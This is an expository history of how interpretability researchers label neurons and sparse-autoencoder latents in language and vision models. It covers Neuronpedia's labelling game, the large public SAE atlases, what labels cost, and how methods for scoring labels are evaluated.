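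Lin announced the site after three weeks' work. He wanted it to become a Wikipedia for neurons, written by people playing a game that required no technical knowledge. He imagined millions of daily players, weekly contests and national leaderboards, with AI companies adding new models for the public to explain.

Players saw one neuron at a time as a puzzle, with its top activating examples as clues. They could vote for an existing label, write their own or skip the neuron. The first puzzles all came from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. An advanced mode showed each label's author and score, and let players enter their own text to see whether the neuron fired.

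Some players used that last option to test their guesses. Several comments preserved on Neuronpedia appear to concern a single direction. One player objected that "historical" was too broad a label for a direction that fired on Greek and Persian figures. Others noticed that it also fired on fictional characters, and one suggested that it was detecting titles containing "the" or "of". Someone then tried a sentence about two characters from the video game *Diablo*, "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder". The direction fired on both uses of "the", though only weakly on the second. The player still couldn't explain why it fired on Zeus and Obi-Wan.

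When a player submitted a label, a model used it to simulate the neuron's activations, and the site scored the label using OpenAI's method. Scoring each label cost about $0.24, which Lin initially paid himself. He limited players to three new labels a day, then raised the limit to ten. At that price, scoring 3,000 labels would cost $720, and scoring one new label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $74,000.

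Clicking on a label cast a vote and moved to the next puzzle, so some people voted by accident until Lin added a warning. Several people worried that seeing others' answers first would bias their own. Lin showed the answers partly to avoid near-duplicates, such as "banana" and "bananas", which could split the vote and let a worse label win. He also gave players a point for skipping so that they would have no reason to vote for bad labels.

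By version 1.0, the site had become a role-playing game with pixel art. Players wrote labels in Explain Mode and checked other people's in Dig Mode, where they earned "Bones" to spend on hats for their characters and pets. Lin hoped that scored human labels would help train models to explain neurons accurately (Lin 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Lin also planned to train a better scorer on the data.

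The data contained a small error that the players couldn't see. In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of their activation function. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size probably changed few labels. Lin submitted corrections to OpenAI's code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/automated-interpretability issues and pull requests*.

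### Did the players beat GPT-4?

When Lin released version 1.0, players had written more than 3,000 labels, and over half had scored higher than GPT-4's. The total later passed 10,000, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher. Ignoring ties, that is roughly the share one would expect if players and GPT-4 were equally good at labeling, so it is not clear evidence that the players were better.

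The neurons weren't a random sample either. Players could vote for GPT-4's label if they liked it and had a reason to write their own if they thought it was poor, so the comparison probably included too many of GPT-4's failures. They could also skip neurons that made no sense to them. The same people might have done worse if they had labeled a random set of neurons without seeing GPT-4's answers first.

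Lin first announced the game to an online community with a strong interest in AI safety, and early players included interpretability researchers. The players were therefore not typical members of the public, and their results are weak evidence of how a casual player would do.

Repeated attempts further complicate the comparison. Suppose a player has a 30% chance of beating GPT-4 with each independent attempt. After three attempts at the same neuron, the chance of having beaten it at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This effect disappears if the published figures count every submission, including failed ones, but players could still learn which wording scored well. One player, who had decided that GPT's label missed an important feature, apologised for "spamming answers" while trying different phrasings. Another followed their first label with a slightly worse one because the first hadn't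 shown up as beating GPT.

All of these scores depended on a model's ability to apply a label, and Lin listed scoring first among the game's flaws. He described a neuron whose top examples include "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label would be "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scores higher.

For example, in the text "She fed a black cat today", the neuron fires only on "cat". Given the label "the word 'cat'", the simulator predicts 10 on "cat" and 0 elsewhere, for a score of 1. The longer label also mentions a colour, so the simulator might predict 5 on "black" as well, which would reduce the score to 0.88. The shorter label would lose points on a sentence about a cat with no colour before it, but the top examples include no such sentence and the random excerpts seldom would. A player who correctly included the colours in a label could therefore score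 lower than GPT-4 for doing so.

Players complained about results like this, citing "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points" and a correct answer that "got a very low ranking". One player who held the top score on a neuron wrote that somebody else's label was better. Players sometimes preferred a lower-scoring label, but these are a few comments from people with a stake in the outcome, so they can't show how often the scorer was wrong.

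The game collected some human judgements that could have served as a check. By version 1.0, players had cast more than 500 votes, about one for every six labels. Lin also reported that players had verified over 2,000 labels in Dig Mode, but didn't give the proportion that passed. These checks didn't affect the scores because he hadn't yet had time to connect the two modes.

The results show only that volunteers could often write labels at least as useful to the simulator as GPT-4's, on neurons they had chosen. That fits OpenAI's finding that its contractors did better than GPT-4. The results don't show that half the players' labels were right. GPT-4's labels scored low on GPT-2 XL, so some of the winning labels on the smaller model may have been poor too. More controlled comparisons between human and model labels came later.

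### Neurons with several meanings

Many players found neurons that responded to unrelated things, a problem no scorer could have solved. They described these neurons as "a polysemantic mess" or as having "at least two meanings", and one wondered what "shalt thou" could have in common with "comes". Another was no longer surprised: "it's a neuron, what do you expect". Neel Nanda, the creator of Neuroscope, suggested a button for reporting such neurons. The reports would have been useful because a skipped neuron could also mean that the player was tired.

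Lin considered letting players vote for several labels at once, but each label would describe only part of what the neuron responds to and so tend to score badly. Lin also considered encouraging combined labels such as "cat or tomato or purple", but a label listing five meanings is awkward to read, and players could submit the same list in a different order.

Hoagy Cunningham and his colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to find directions that were easier to interpret than neurons. In a comment on Lin's launch announcement, Cunningham offered to do the same for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. By version 1.0, players could label about 3,000 directions found by Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart, although around 800 activated only weakly. Players also labelled directions from OpenAI. One player was impressed by a direction that seemed to respond to plot summaries rather than to any particular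 word. Another complained that a direction from OpenAI still seemed to have several meanings.

### Why the game closed

Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 and began hosting sparse autoencoders for researchers, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, a researcher who trained them. Lin later wrote that the game had helped with only part of one specific research question, while the platform could help many more researchers.

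Lin had predicted ten ways in which the project might fail when he launched it, and this wasn't among them. His list was:

- too few people would care about AI safety
- neurons would be the wrong unit, and the site would be unable to adapt
- even the best human labels would not be good
- the scoring would be bad and impossible to improve
- the game would not be engaging enough
- there would be bugs
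- the money would run out
- AI companies would shut the site down with legal threats
- abusive users or spam would overwhelm it
- the work would be too slow to stop misaligned AI

The game never attracted the millions of players that Lin had imagined. It's unclear whether this was because people didn't care about AI safety or because the game wasn't fun enough. Some early players found it addictive and asked for a higher daily limit. Lin thought that word games such as Wordle were more satisfying because they have a definite answer, while Neuronpedia's players could lose because of a score that seemed unfair.

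When version 1.0 came out, a three-month grant was about to end, and Lin had been using his savings to keep the site running. He asked for more grants and offered to sell equity. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* credits the funding site's team as the project's first donors. Longer-term support came when the project changed direction, with *Announcing Neuronpedia* reporting a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The site survived its bugs, including a server that ran out of memory soon after launch. There is no sign of a legal threat or a serious spam problem, and Lin later thanked OpenAI's alignment team for its help.

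The scoring did prove bad, and the game closed before Lin could fix it. His worry about human labels therefore remains unresolved, since the main evidence against them was their low scores. He was too pessimistic about the chances of improvement, because later researchers developed other ways to score labels. A few months of labelling GPT-2 Small could not have settled whether such work could help stop misaligned AI.

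His warning about neurons was the most accurate, but it was only partly right. Players' complaints and OpenAI's own experiments both suggested that individual neurons were often poor things to label. But the site adapted. Lin began adding directions found by other researchers before the game closed, and later uploaded more than 3,000 of Bloom's directions for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. By 2026, Neuronpedia again had pages for millions of neurons.

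## Sparse autoencoders and shared hosting, 2024

In October 2023, while Neuronpedia's players were still trying to explain neurons, Anthropic tested whether the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made better atlas entries than neurons, and put both online for anyone to browse. Over the next year, other groups copied the design of those pages, trained SAEs on public models and released tens of millions of latents.

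### Why latents replaced neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation samples from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the model's training text is Arabic, but Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Someone browsing the neurons would have missed this, because the team found only one Arabic example when it searched every neuron's top 20 examples.

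The team chose that latent partly because software can easily recognise Arabic, so the latent may not be typical. For a fairer comparison, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a mix of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored weak and strong activations separately, 412 ranges in all, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks below their top examples. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a guess.

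That gap is large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author. The gap was smaller in a test with Anthropic's language model Claude, which used a label to predict whether the latent or neuron would promote a given output token. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels were based only on input text, so the result also suggests that a latent's effects tend to match its inputs, at least in a model with one layer.

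Switching to latents had a drawback. A model has a fixed number of neurons, but whoever trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has, and that number changes what the latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had one for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The team called this feature splitting. An atlas of latents therefore catalogues features at one level of detail, and a reader who finds no page for a narrow concept can't conclude that the model lacks it.

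Latents recurred more reliably than neurons. The team trained a second copy of the model from a different random start and looked for each latent's closest match there. The median correlation between the activations of a latent and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### From a company's browser to a public host

Anthropic's browser covered 90 SAEs, all trained on the company's own one-layer models. Each latent had a page showing text examples, the tokens it promoted, and how the model's predictions changed when the team removed it. A second view showed every latent active on each token of 25 fixed passages.

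Callum McDougall then wrote SAE Vis, open-source software that makes similar pages for other SAEs. His announcement, *SAE-VIS*, describes two kinds of page, one centred on a latent and the other on a user-supplied prompt. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the library had saved them from writing their own. Neuronpedia used it too, and a later offshoot, *SAEDashboard*, produces pages in bulk.

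In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs with 24,576 latents each, which he described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE took about three hours to train. The week before, an SAE twice that size had taken him 20 hours and perhaps $10 of computing. At that hourly rate, the whole set would have cost about $18. Bloom published his training code, and a reader found an error in it within a day. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the SAEs were still good, but that he had given one technique too much credit for the small number of latents that never fired.

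Lin put part of Bloom's set on Neuronpedia, and the two rebuilt the site as a hosting service. Researchers could fill in a short form to have Neuronpedia host their own SAEs. By late March, visitors could type in a sentence and see which of Bloom's nearly 300,000 latents it activated most.

Other groups soon used Neuronpedia. Its list of releases for GPT-2 Small includes SAEs for attention layers in March 2024, a set from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in May and one from OpenAI in June. Users could fetch the underlying data one page at a time. Bloom passed on a request not to do this "100,000 times in a loop", along with an offer to supply large amounts directly.

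Shared hosting also gave pages a better chance of lasting. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface for exploring and steering one of Meta's Llama models through its latents. By February 2026 the company had deprecated both the interface and its API. Bloom's SAEs were still on Neuronpedia that year.

### How to make an atlas

The work starts with choosing a model and a place inside it. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained most of their SAEs on base models, which continue a piece of text. They covered 3 of the 42 layers in the chatbot version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, so anyone investigating why that chatbot refuses a request has few pages on the chatbot itself. Layer numbers can also mislead, because layer 6 means the residual stream before block 6 in Bloom's set but after block 6 in Llama Scope.

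Training the SAE requires choosing its size and how many latents may be active at once. The atlas has no page for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer's activations with the output of the 4,096-latent SAE, the model lost 21% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, compared with 5.5% for an SAE 32 times larger. Bloom reported that GPT-2 Small's average prediction loss was about 3.3 normally and 3.57 with his worst SAE in place. A commenter estimated from memory that a rise of 0.3 was roughly the gap between two public models, one with nearly seven times as many parameters as the other. Another contributor thought that was probably about right, but pointed out that the models used different data and split text differently.

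A finished SAE is easy to misuse. A reader who tested two of Bloom's SAEs got much worse losses than Bloom had. Bloom then got bad results with one of the reader's SAEs. His code subtracted the decoder's offset from the activations before encoding them, and the reader's SAE wasn't built for that. A settings page can prevent some of this confusion. Neuronpedia's page for Bloom's first SAE lists its training data, the length of the passages and its exact place in the model. By contrast, for one layer of Llama Scope's larger SAEs, Neuronpedia displays only "No Configuration Found".

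Next, the atlas maker runs a sample of text through the model and the SAE. A latent that never fires on the sample gets a blank page, so the choice of text determines which pages are blank. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports running 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token passages, through SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of the latents never fired, which would leave almost 20,000 blank pages per layer. The share fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, and to 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the SAEs' training data.

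The atlas maker must also decide which activations to store. The SAEs in that study had fewer than 60 active latents per token, so 10 million tokens could produce up to 600 million activations per SAE. A page can show only a few dozen, usually the strongest. In the same study, labels written from the strongest activations were concise and specific but fitted weaker ones less well. Labels written from examples across the full range of activation strengths covered more of the latent's behaviour but were sometimes too broad.

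The promoted tokens come from the shortcut described earlier. Sometimes the list has an obvious theme. For example, one latent on Neuronpedia, from layer 23 of Llama Scope, promotes "monitor", "follow" and "watch". The alternative is to remove the latent and measure what changes, as Anthropic's browser did. This takes more computing but also captures effects the shortcut misses.

Listing the tokens that a latent promotes can help a language model label it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asked a model to label a latent that fired on prepositions, punctuation and other tokens with nothing obvious in common. The model found no pattern until it reached the promoted tokens, which included "her", "she" and "herself", and then revised its label. But EleutherAI found that this kind of extra information didn't significantly improve labels on average, and that the model tended to overthink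 and give vague labels.

The choice of explainer model and prompt can determine how specific a label is. For one latent of a Llama chatbot, Neuronpedia lists a first label, "scientific texts", from Google's gemini-2.0-flash, and a second, about the protein complex PRC2, from OpenAI's o4-mini.

The last step is to index the pages for search. A label search can find only what an explainer noticed and put into words, so a biologist looking for PRC2 would probably miss the latent if it had only its first label. Searching by activation avoids this problem because the biologist can enter a sentence about PRC2 and see which latents fire most strongly, regardless of their labels. This works only if the biologist can think of a suitable sentence, and it requires a server to run the model in addition to a database.

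### What a label costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2, about the number in a set of SAEs with 131,000 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. Dividing by 1.5 million gives the cost per label. For comparison, the last row gives the 8 cents that Hernandez and colleagues paid per description of a vision neuron.

| Method | 1.5 million labels | One label |
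|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier automatic methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.087 cents |
| One online worker per label | $120,000 | 8 cents |

Labels from earlier automatic methods cost more than descriptions from paid workers. With Llama 3.1, a worker's description cost about 92 times as much as an automatic label.

Most of the saving came from checking labels more cheaply. EleutherAI's price list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts the cost of writing a million labels at $3,400 and of scoring them by simulation, the method OpenAI used in 2023, at $96,000. EleutherAI replaced simulation with simpler questions, such as whether a latent would fire anywhere in a passage, which cost $2,540 per million labels with only five passages per label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later put the cost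 of writing at $200 per million labels and of checking each label against 100 passages at $588 per 100,000 labels, which makes checking a label almost 30 times as expensive as writing it.

EleutherAI had models label 350 latents and one of its researchers label 35, and found the results similar. The human sample was small, and EleutherAI noted that people don't always write with the scoring test in mind. But models didn't need to write better labels than people to replace them, because labeling by hand takes so long. At 3.6 minutes per label, the pace of an expert on a later project, one person would need 90,000 hours to label 1.5 million latents, or about 45 years of full-time work.

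At these prices, having people label whole atlases no longer made economic sense. There was more reason to have people check labels, since a model could now produce a million that nobody had read. At the expert's pace, a person could label a random sample of 1,000 latents in 60 hours, enough for a useful comparison with the model's labels. A single researcher could also afford to relabel an atlas. At the Llama price, new labels for all of Bloom's latents would cost about $260, though this was many times the cost of training his SAEs.

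### Three large releases

Between August and October 2024, three groups released atlases, or the material for them, on a much larger scale than Bloom's.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Entries | over 30 million latents | about 21 million latents | 458,752 neurons |
| Main material released | SAEs | SAEs | labels and an explainer |

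For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of the two smaller models, at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the neurons, and the residual stream. They covered three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, the largest with about a million latents. The total is over 2,000 if versions that allow more or fewer latents to be active at once are included. The licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs with credit, and Neuronpedia hosted an interactive demonstration.

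Few outside groups could have done this, because the team used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations. Storing the activations for a few months was still at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Earlier work on the largest models had mostly used proprietary ones, so outsiders couldn't build on it. The team warned that many of its 30 million latents probably overlap, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality.

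Llama Scope, from He and colleagues, covers one model more evenly, with SAEs of two sizes at four places in every layer. The larger size has 131,072 latents, and the full set has almost 21 million. Neither release depended on its creators for labels. Neuronpedia's bot requested many of the Llama Scope labels, including one for a latent that responds to the word "description". EleutherAI worked with Neuronpedia to publish labels for several of the Gemma Scope sets. Later releases, including Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope, followed the same pattern. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Neuronpedia hosts Qwen Scope.

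The third release, from a new research organisation called Transluce, returned to labelling neurons and covered every one in the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-8B. *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from its founders, presents the labelling system as one of three demonstrations, alongside an interface for examining and steering the model.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Neurons in the model they studied can have negative or positive activations, so the team labelled the two extremes separately. For example, one neuron is most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

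To train the explainer, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each extreme of 2,000 neurons. A second model, the simulator, scored each candidate by OpenAI's method on text withheld from GPT-4o-mini, and the team kept the best one. Scores varied widely. For one neuron, five of the candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the winner was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The team trained GPT-4o-mini further on the winning labels, then used it to write 25 candidates for each extreme of every neuron in the model under study, again keeping the best.

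The simulator was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the team trained for the task, because prompting a larger model would have been too slow. The project cost about $21,100, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Each candidate cost about 0.07 cents to write, close to EleutherAI's price for Llama 3.1. Transluce's labels cost more because the team paid for 50 candidates per neuron and for the computing to choose between them.

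The team compared its automatic labels with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. Four experts tried the task, and the one with the best scores, an author of the study, wrote the full set in six hours. The expert saw the same kind of examples as the explainer and could revise a label after seeing the simulator's score. On fresh text, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

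This is good evidence that the explainer could match a careful person on this test, but weaker evidence that its labels were better. The expert tried about three labels per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written labels, and the team acknowledged that it might score labels highly for patterns that mean nothing to people. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34, and the automatic labels scored higher on 65 neurons. Wording may explain some of the differences. For a neuron that responds to terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, the automatic label scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, though both identified the topic correctly.

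Choi and colleagues chose neurons because they found the labels useful without the extra computing needed to train SAEs. Their interface still turned up neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggested that superposition might be the cause, and that seeing these unrelated activations could help explain a model's mistakes. A user of Llama-3.1-8B could now consult an atlas of latents for the base model or an atlas of neurons for the chatbot, but a page in one had no direct counterpart in the other.

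## Tests of whether labels are right, 2024 to 2026

Atlases contained millions of labels that nobody had read, so users needed automatic scores to tell good labels from bad. In 2024, scoring methods that needed less compute replaced simulation. Over the next two years, researchers found several ways a poor label can score well and some ways a correct label can mislead.

### Detection and fuzzing

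In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI's researchers gave the scorer an easier task than predicting an activation for every token. A latent is almost always inactive, so they argue that a good label should mainly let a reader distinguish text that activates it from text that doesn't.

Detection tests a label on whole passages. A scorer model reads the label and five passages in random order, then decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. The marked tokens activated the latent in some passages but not in others.

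Suppose a latent fires only on "tight end", a position in American football, and has the label "the football position 'tight end'". With invented results for 200 passages, a fuzzing test might go like this:

| | Scorer accepts the marks | Scorer rejects the marks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marks on tokens that activate the latent | 95 | 5 |
| Marks on other tokens | 2 | 98 |

The scorer is right 95 + 98 = 193 times out of 200, so the label scores 0.965. Guessing would score about 0.5.

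The label "football positions" is too broad for the same latent, but it will also score about 0.965 if the wrong marks are on random tokens from random web pages, because hardly any of those tokens will be football positions. If the wrong marks are on "running back" and "guard" instead, the scorer might accept 90 of the 100. The broad label would then score (95 + 10) / 200, or 0.525, while the narrow label's score would barely change.

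EleutherAI's team acknowledged that random passages can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in one context, because most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text. The team suggested taking harder negative examples from latents with similar directions, and cited earlier findings that many labels don't distinguish such latents. Its instructions to the fuzzing scorer are also lenient. One practice question is about football positions, "specifically the tight end position", but the model answer accepts marks on "running backs".

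Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different faults in labels. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because linking verbs are very common and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the latent. Another label, for web addresses that contain search terms, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires the model to identify which parts of the address activate the latent.

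Scores are more informative when they compare two labels for the same latent. An explainer used one latent's strongest examples to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A label written from examples across the whole range of activations added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance.

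The team also asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This supports using fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation. But the ratings don't test whether a label is too broad, since "football positions" fits every passage about a tight end even if the feature responds only to tight ends.

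### Scoring what a latent does

Some latents are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by what activates them. For these, the same team devised intervention scoring, which tests whether a label describes how the output changes when someone changes the latent.

The model first continues a prompt normally, producing text *g*, then continues it again with the latent altered, producing text *i*. A scorer model reads each text and estimates the probability of the label *z* given that text. The score is the average, over many prompts, of

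log *p*(*z* | *i*) − log *p*(*z* | *g*)

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that the altered text typically makes the label about twice as probable.

Pushing any latent hard enough can make the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, which makes the latent look easy to describe. The team therefore compared latents only at equal push strength, measured by how far the push shifted the model's next-token probabilities. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights, and real labels scored higher than labels assigned at random.

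Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A latent with a poor fuzzing score may therefore have an effect that is easy to describe, so an atlas that hides low-scoring labels could omit some of the latents most useful for steering.

### Why top examples mislead human raters

Most crowd studies have used the same design as the early vision galleries, in which raters see a neuron's top images and say whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strong activations that the label covers. If a neuron fires only on Alpine ibex, the label "animals" gets a perfect score, although the neuron ignores almost every other animal. The paper also proposes two sanity checks for scoring methods. Many common methods failed them, giving the same score after massive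 changes to the data recording which images contained the concept.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, ran a crowd study without this flaw. They scored each label by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 images in a test set:

*ρ* = (1/*N*) Σ *ãᵢ* *c̃ᵢ*

Here *ãᵢ* is the neuron's activation on image *i*, and *c̃ᵢ* is 1 if the concept is present in the image and 0 if not. Both are then rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A label now scores lower if the neuron doesn't activate on images that fit it, or activates on images that don't.

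Computing the activations costs almost nothing, but people have to judge whether each image shows the concept. At 0.4 cents per judgement and three judgements per image, a full test of one label would cost $600.

Testing a random sample of images is cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none, so the correlation can't be estimated. The team instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the bias this creates. The ideal probability of picking an image is proportional to |*ãᵢ* *c̃ᵢ*|, its contribution to the correlation. Since *c̃ᵢ* isn't known until the raters supply it, the team used a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image.

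The correction gives an image one fortieth of its normal weight if it is 40 times as likely to be in the sample as it would be under random selection. The team also made a fifth of the draws at random, so that images SigLIP wrongly dismissed could still appear and no image could count for more than five times its normal weight.

Importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about one thirteenth as many images. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For about half of the neurons tested, SigLIP recognised it almost perfectly, and the average error with 180 images fell from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error stayed at 27%.

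**Pooling the ratings.** Raters on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, most of the "yes" answers will then be mistakes. The team used Bayes' rule to turn several ratings into a probability that the concept is present. If *m* raters each err with probability *η*, *k* of them say yes, and the probability before anyone looks is *π*, the result is

*π*(1 − *η*)^*k* *η*^(*m* − *k*) / [*π*(1 − *η*)^*k* *η*^(*m* − *k*) + (1 − *π*) *η*^*k* (1 − *η*)^(*m* − *k*)]

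If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote would record the concept as present. With a starting probability of 5%, the formula gives only a 15% probability that it is present, and even three yes votes give only 66%. The team could also take the starting probability from SigLIP. If that were 90%, two yes votes out of three would raise it to 97%.

Pooling reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the whole study by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The first version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had estimated a factor of about 150. It also estimated the raters' error rate at 13%, based on a trial with five neurons, while the final version used ten.

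### Which labelling methods won

The team tested 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. Five methods labelled every neuron, for a total of 1,000 labels. Three raters judged 180 images for each label. The table averages the two networks' results. "Ratings alone" starts every image at the same probability, and the last column starts each image at SigLIP's estimate.

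| Method | How it finds a label | Ratings alone | Ratings with SigLIP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear Explanations | picks the concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches activations to concepts using CLIP | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | picks the best-fitting class from a labelled dataset | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | has a language model run experiments on the neuron | 0.072 | 0.112 |
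| Describe-and-Dissect | has language models describe the top images | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations did best, although it normally combines several weighted concepts and was limited to one in this study. Oikarinen and colleagues think this was because it was the only method fitted to the whole range of activations. The two methods based on large language models wrote some of the best individual labels, but others were too specific or wrong. MAIA cost about $65 in fees for 100 ResNet neurons and would have taken about 255 hours to label the whole layer, compared with about one hour for Linear Explanations. Two older methods, Network Dissection and MILAN, scored too low in an automatic first round to go on to the human raters.

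Linear Explanations used a version of SigLIP to choose its labels, so a score that also relies on SigLIP may favour it. *Beyond Top Activations* reports results from ratings alone. In these, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, with a statistically significant lead over INVERT and the two language-model methods but not over CLIP-Dissect. A separate test used each method's labels to find neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. Linear Explanations did best again, but on photographs of places it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726.

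Even the winning scores are low, partly because the ratings were noisy. Agreement among the raters was poor, at 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three members of the team reached 0.77 when they rated images in a smaller test. The scores are also low partly because some neurons don't match a single concept. One ResNet neuron fired on both trains and invertebrates, while the label for a ViT neuron that seemed to fire only on ibex and mountain goats scored above 0.5.

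The study also gives some reason to doubt that human raters are needed. In the ten-neuron trial, where the correct answers were known, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label. The main study used 540 per label, and with that many, human ratings improved on SigLIP only when combined with it. The trial probably overstated SigLIP's accuracy because its concepts were chosen for being unambiguous. Raters without expertise may also favour simple labels over precise ones.

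All of this work concerns neurons in vision networks. The team expects language-model explainers to do better on SAE latents, whose top examples are more representative. The ranking may therefore not apply to the 2024 atlases, but the objection to rating only top examples does.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Huang and colleagues' test of 300 high-scoring GPT-2 XL labels is still the strongest evidence from language models. A measure that penalised both false predictions and missed activations correlated at −0.1 with the original score. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but the result means that a label scoring 0.95 deserved no more trust than one scoring 0.82.

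The same team tried reading a concept from several neurons at once. With a single neuron and a simple classifier, a neuron with the right label scored 0.60 and a random one 0.29. With 16 neurons, the ones with the most relevant labels scored 0.73 and random ones 0.69. Information about a concept is apparently spread so widely that almost any small group of neurons contains it, so reading the concept from a labelled group is poor evidence that the group is special.

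Labels can also depend on the text used to produce them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. It attributes this illusion partly to the geometry of the model's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences.

Changing activations, rather than just observing them, can also create an illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that replacing the activations along a chosen direction may change the model's answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway, which makes it look as if the model uses that direction when it doesn't. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under the paper's definition. They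 attributed the examples found in practice to how the experimenters had trained and evaluated their directions, though they thought the paper had moved the field forward. The dispute concerned directions that researchers had searched for to control a particular behaviour, and it does not invalidate intervention scoring. But it is a reason to check that an altered latent behaves as it would in ordinary text.

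### Latents from a model that has learned nothing

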